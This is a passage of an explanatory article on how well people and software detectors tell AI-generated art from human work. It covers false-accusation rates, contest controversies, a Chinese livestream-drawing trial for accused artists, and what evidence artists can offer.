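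The team tested five detectors and three groups of people: 177 crowdworkers, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered, and 13 artists known for their skill at spotting AI images. Each person saw 20 pictures, and the team left out "not sure" answers. The table's last column applies the base-rate formula to a forum where 5% of pictures are AI-generated.

| Judge | Accuracy | Human works called AI | AI-generated images missed | Share of accusations that are right at 5% |
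|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59.2% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 7% |
| Professional artists | 75.3% | 23.5% | 25.4% | 14% |
| Expert artists | 83.0% | 20.8% | 14.6% | 18% |
| Illuminarty | 72.7% | 67.4% | 4.7% | 7% |
| AI or Not | 90.7% | 24.5% | 1.1% | 18% |
| Hive | 98.0% | 0% | 3.2% | 78% to 100% |

Judging by Hive's figures, the test counted about 210 human works, because the team used the other 70 to test AI upscaling. Hive flagged none of the 210, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.4%, so the last column gives a range. The two research detectors, DIRE and DE-FAKE, had not been trained on much art and did little better than guessing. One version of DIRE flagged 99% of the human works.

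The expert artists looked for things that a painter would not or could not do. In one AI-generated watercolour, white strokes lay over dark ones, which is impossible with transparent paint. But they also mistook human errors for signs of AI. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place, and experts attributed this to a generator when the artist had been careless. Beginners make more such mistakes, so they are probably more likely to be falsely accused when judged this way. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites other research suggesting that new artists are also at more risk because they don't yet have a recognisable style.

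Artists are also judged repeatedly. Suppose that people as skilled as Ha's experts look once at each of 20 pictures that an artist made without AI. If their errors were independent, they would have about a 99% chance of flagging at least one picture as AI-generated. Even a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.4% would have about a 25% chance. Real errors probably cluster in certain styles, so some artists would face much less suspicion and others much more.

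The software's mistakes depended more on its training data. Hive missed six of the 70 images from Adobe's Firefly, then the newest of the generators, and was unsure about three. It also did badly on images altered with Glaze, a tool that makes nearly invisible changes to stop AI models from copying an artist's style. Three members of Ha's team had helped develop Glaze. At the tool's high setting, Hive missed 32.4% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the human works.

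Ha and colleagues then paired Hive with one expert per picture and accepted the verdict given with more confidence. On Glazed pictures, pairing raised accuracy from 87.1% for Hive alone to 92.5% and cut the share of AI-generated images missed from 19.7% to 8.8%, without adding false positives. On unaltered pictures, it lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 92.2% and raised false positives from none to 8.1%. The researchers recommend mixed teams, but for an artist in Moran's position, adding an expert to Hive would have increased the risk of being wrongly flagged.

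### Newer tests on art

These rates apply to the generators of early 2024. Later evidence suggests that the public has not become much better at telling AI art from human art. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test from late 2024 in which 11,123 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten judged 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. The readers were right 60.6% of the time. They called 37% of the human works AI and 42% of the AI images human. Their d′ was about 0.5, the same as for Ha's crowdworkers, though the organiser had removed AI images with obvious faults.

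People were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human if they had named it as a favourite, and the difference was almost the same for human and AI-generated pictures. The data can't show whether people thought a picture was human because they liked it or liked it because they thought it was human. If liking a picture even partly explains the judgement, an artist whose style a moderator dislikes is at a disadvantage. Readers who most disliked AI art were only slightly more accurate than those who liked it most (63.9% against 60.3%).

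Software, by contrast, tends to miss images from new generators. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on art from older versions of Stable Diffusion and tested them on 10,000 images from a newer one, version 3.5 Medium. The detectors mistook many of the new images for human work but seldom flagged human art as AI. An outdated detector is therefore less likely to accuse an honest artist than to miss a dishonest one. Its "human" verdict does little to clear an accused artist, because someone using a new generator could often get the same result.

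### Prizes for the wrong kind of picture

Contest judges make both kinds of error too. In 2023 the German photographer Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with *Pseudomnesia: The Electrician*, which looks like a 1940s portrait of two women. Eldagsen had made it with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. *The camera never lies?* (Seymour, 2023) reports that Eldagsen walked on stage uninvited at the April ceremony, refused the prize, and later wrote that the entry was meant to find out whether contests were prepared for AI images.

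The organisers knew that AI was involved before they announced the winner, so this was not a simple false negative. In Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images*, Eldagsen describes learning of the selection in mid-February, immediately telling the organisers how the picture was made, and letting them choose between disqualifying it and awarding the prize with a public discussion of the problems. The organisers agree that Eldagsen told them before the announcement on 14 March, but say that the word used was "co-creation" and that they relied on the assurances every entrant gives. If Eldagsen's dates are right, the judges chose the picture without knowing about the AI, and the organisers kept it after learning that AI was at least partly involved.

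In 2024 Miles Astray entered a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. It shows a flamingo in Aruba scratching its belly, so it seems to have no head. The photograph won third place and the public vote, according to CBS News. The jury included people from The New York Times, Getty Images and Christie's. Lily Fierman, who co-founded the company behind the contest, told CBS News that the image was "just surreal enough" to seem AI-made. The jurors had little reason to doubt that it was, because almost nobody enters a real photograph in an AI category.

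The organisers disqualified the photograph once Astray revealed that it was real. Startup Daily's *A photographer trolled an AI art competition with a real photo* reports that Astray called this "completely justified". Fierman was sympathetic to the point behind the stunt. Both photographers had planned to expose the mistake, so neither suffered as Moran did.

More recent disputes are less clear-cut. In September 2026 a heavily AI-edited picture won first place in an American state fair's photography contest, and the organisers promised new rules for next year, according to gen-ai.news' *Photographers Outraged After Heavily AI-Edited Image Wins State Fair Photo Competition* (2026). A detector could not have settled the dispute, which was about how much AI editing a photograph may contain. In November a photographer publicly accused another of presenting AI-generated images of Whitehaven,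 an English harbour town, as real photographs in a portfolio. gen-ai.news' *Photographer Exposes AI-Generated Images in Another Photographer's Portfolio* (2026) describes this as an allegation and includes no response from the accused. Both sides can at least check the images against the real harbour, as was possible with the bridge in Lancaster.

### Drawing live to prove innocence

A Chinese community of artists who draw anime-style characters on commission has created its own trial for artists accused of using AI. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people who had taken part in one. The accuser and the artist each hand a stake, usually two to three times the price of the commission, to an intermediary. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, typically for about two hours, and often learns the subject only when the stream starts.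 Established artists and experienced buyers compare the new picture with the disputed one and vote. In one case, 157 of 202 voters (77.7%) decided that the artist had used AI.

Drawing on a livestream can show that an accused artist has the skill to make the disputed picture, but not that they made it without AI. A skilled artist who used AI to save time can pass this test, while an honest one may fail from nerves. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work, and said that viewers' mockery had ruined their concentration. Some artists avoid correcting a line on camera in case the correction looks suspicious. Artists can also cheat by hiring a stand-in or keeping a reference picture out of view.

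Accusers win most of these bets. One interviewee guessed that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves, and another explained that artists whose work has no visible problems are less likely to be challenged. That may be true, but nobody has an independent record of how the disputed pictures were made, so it is impossible to tell from the results how often voters are right.

Artists who lose these bets face blacklisting, public warnings and lost commissions. Sometimes so many users report them that a commission platform withdraws their certification. One artist whose bet was cancelled still faced online abuse and reported it to the police, who opened a case for insult. "People announce who won, but few ever speak of the psychological problems," the artist said. Shen and colleagues interviewed only three accused artists, none of whom had won, so their study provides little evidence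 about what happens to artists who clear themselves.

### What an artist can show

Ha and colleagues advise illustrators to keep layered files, dated sketches and screen recordings of their drawing process. A photographer can show the raw file, which holds the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor, and the frames taken just before and after. Content credentials can also record edits, but such records led Meta to label some real photographs as AI.

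Shen's interviewees said that layered files and recordings had lost credibility as AI made them easier to fake, and some artists' attempts to prove their innocence made things worse. One accuser pointed out that an artist's video began with clean line work and no rough draft. Another noticed that a highly finished detail in a layered file had no underpainting beneath it. Moran, who had worked over a colleague's draft, might have struggled to satisfy either accuser.

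A real photo's file can also carry the wrong date. In February 2026 a San Diego television station rejected Randy Dible's photographs of two wild flamingos because the files were dated 2000. Dible had never set the camera's clock, according to PetaPixel's *Photographer Has Two Sets of Photos Falsely Accused of Being Fake* (2026). The same day, a stranger bet $1,000 that Dible couldn't prove that some pictures of a surfing spot, taken with a very long lens, were real. Dible settled both questions by taking a reporter to the spot, where the flamingos also happened to appear, but few photographers could offer such proof.

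Evidence is harder to fake if the artist gave it to someone else before any dispute. Moran's studio sends clients each commission at several stages, starting with the sketch, so the client could probably have confirmed how the picture developed if the moderators had asked.

### Who should have to prove what

Moderators have good reasons for acting quickly. AI images take seconds to make, and the moderator who spoke to VICE said that r/Art would soon contain little else if it allowed them. Volunteers can't investigate every post. If half the pictures in a popular style are AI-generated, a moderator as good as Ha's experts would be right about 80% of the time when calling a picture AI-generated. That is good enough for removing a post, provided that the artist can get it restored, but it would mean that one ban in five fell on an innocent artist. Checking layered files only when somebody appeals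 would take little time, and most people who had generated their image from a prompt would have none to send.

Contest organisers have an easier job because they need to check only the likely winners. The Sony organisers relied on entrants' assurances, which were easy to collect but failed when the organisers and Eldagsen understood "co-creation" differently. Asking finalists for raw files, and telling entrants beforehand which edits are allowed, would have caught Eldagsen's picture and Astray's. Clients can reasonably ask for more because they are paying partly for human work, and they can agree with the artist before work starts on what sketches or recordings to provide.

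Asking artists for this evidence is fair because usually nobody else has it. It becomes unfair when the accuser won't look at the evidence, as on r/Art, or treats a refusal as a confession, as many in the Chinese community do. One of Shen's interviewees, an accuser, objected that many artists are too anxious to draw in front of a crowd.

The Chinese bets are fairer than r/Art's procedure in one respect, because an accuser who loses has to pay. The stake can compensate an artist for lost time and perhaps a lost commission, but it doesn't repair the artist's reputation. Shen and colleagues found that the community put far more effort into punishing suspected AI users than into restoring the reputations of artists it had wrongly accused.
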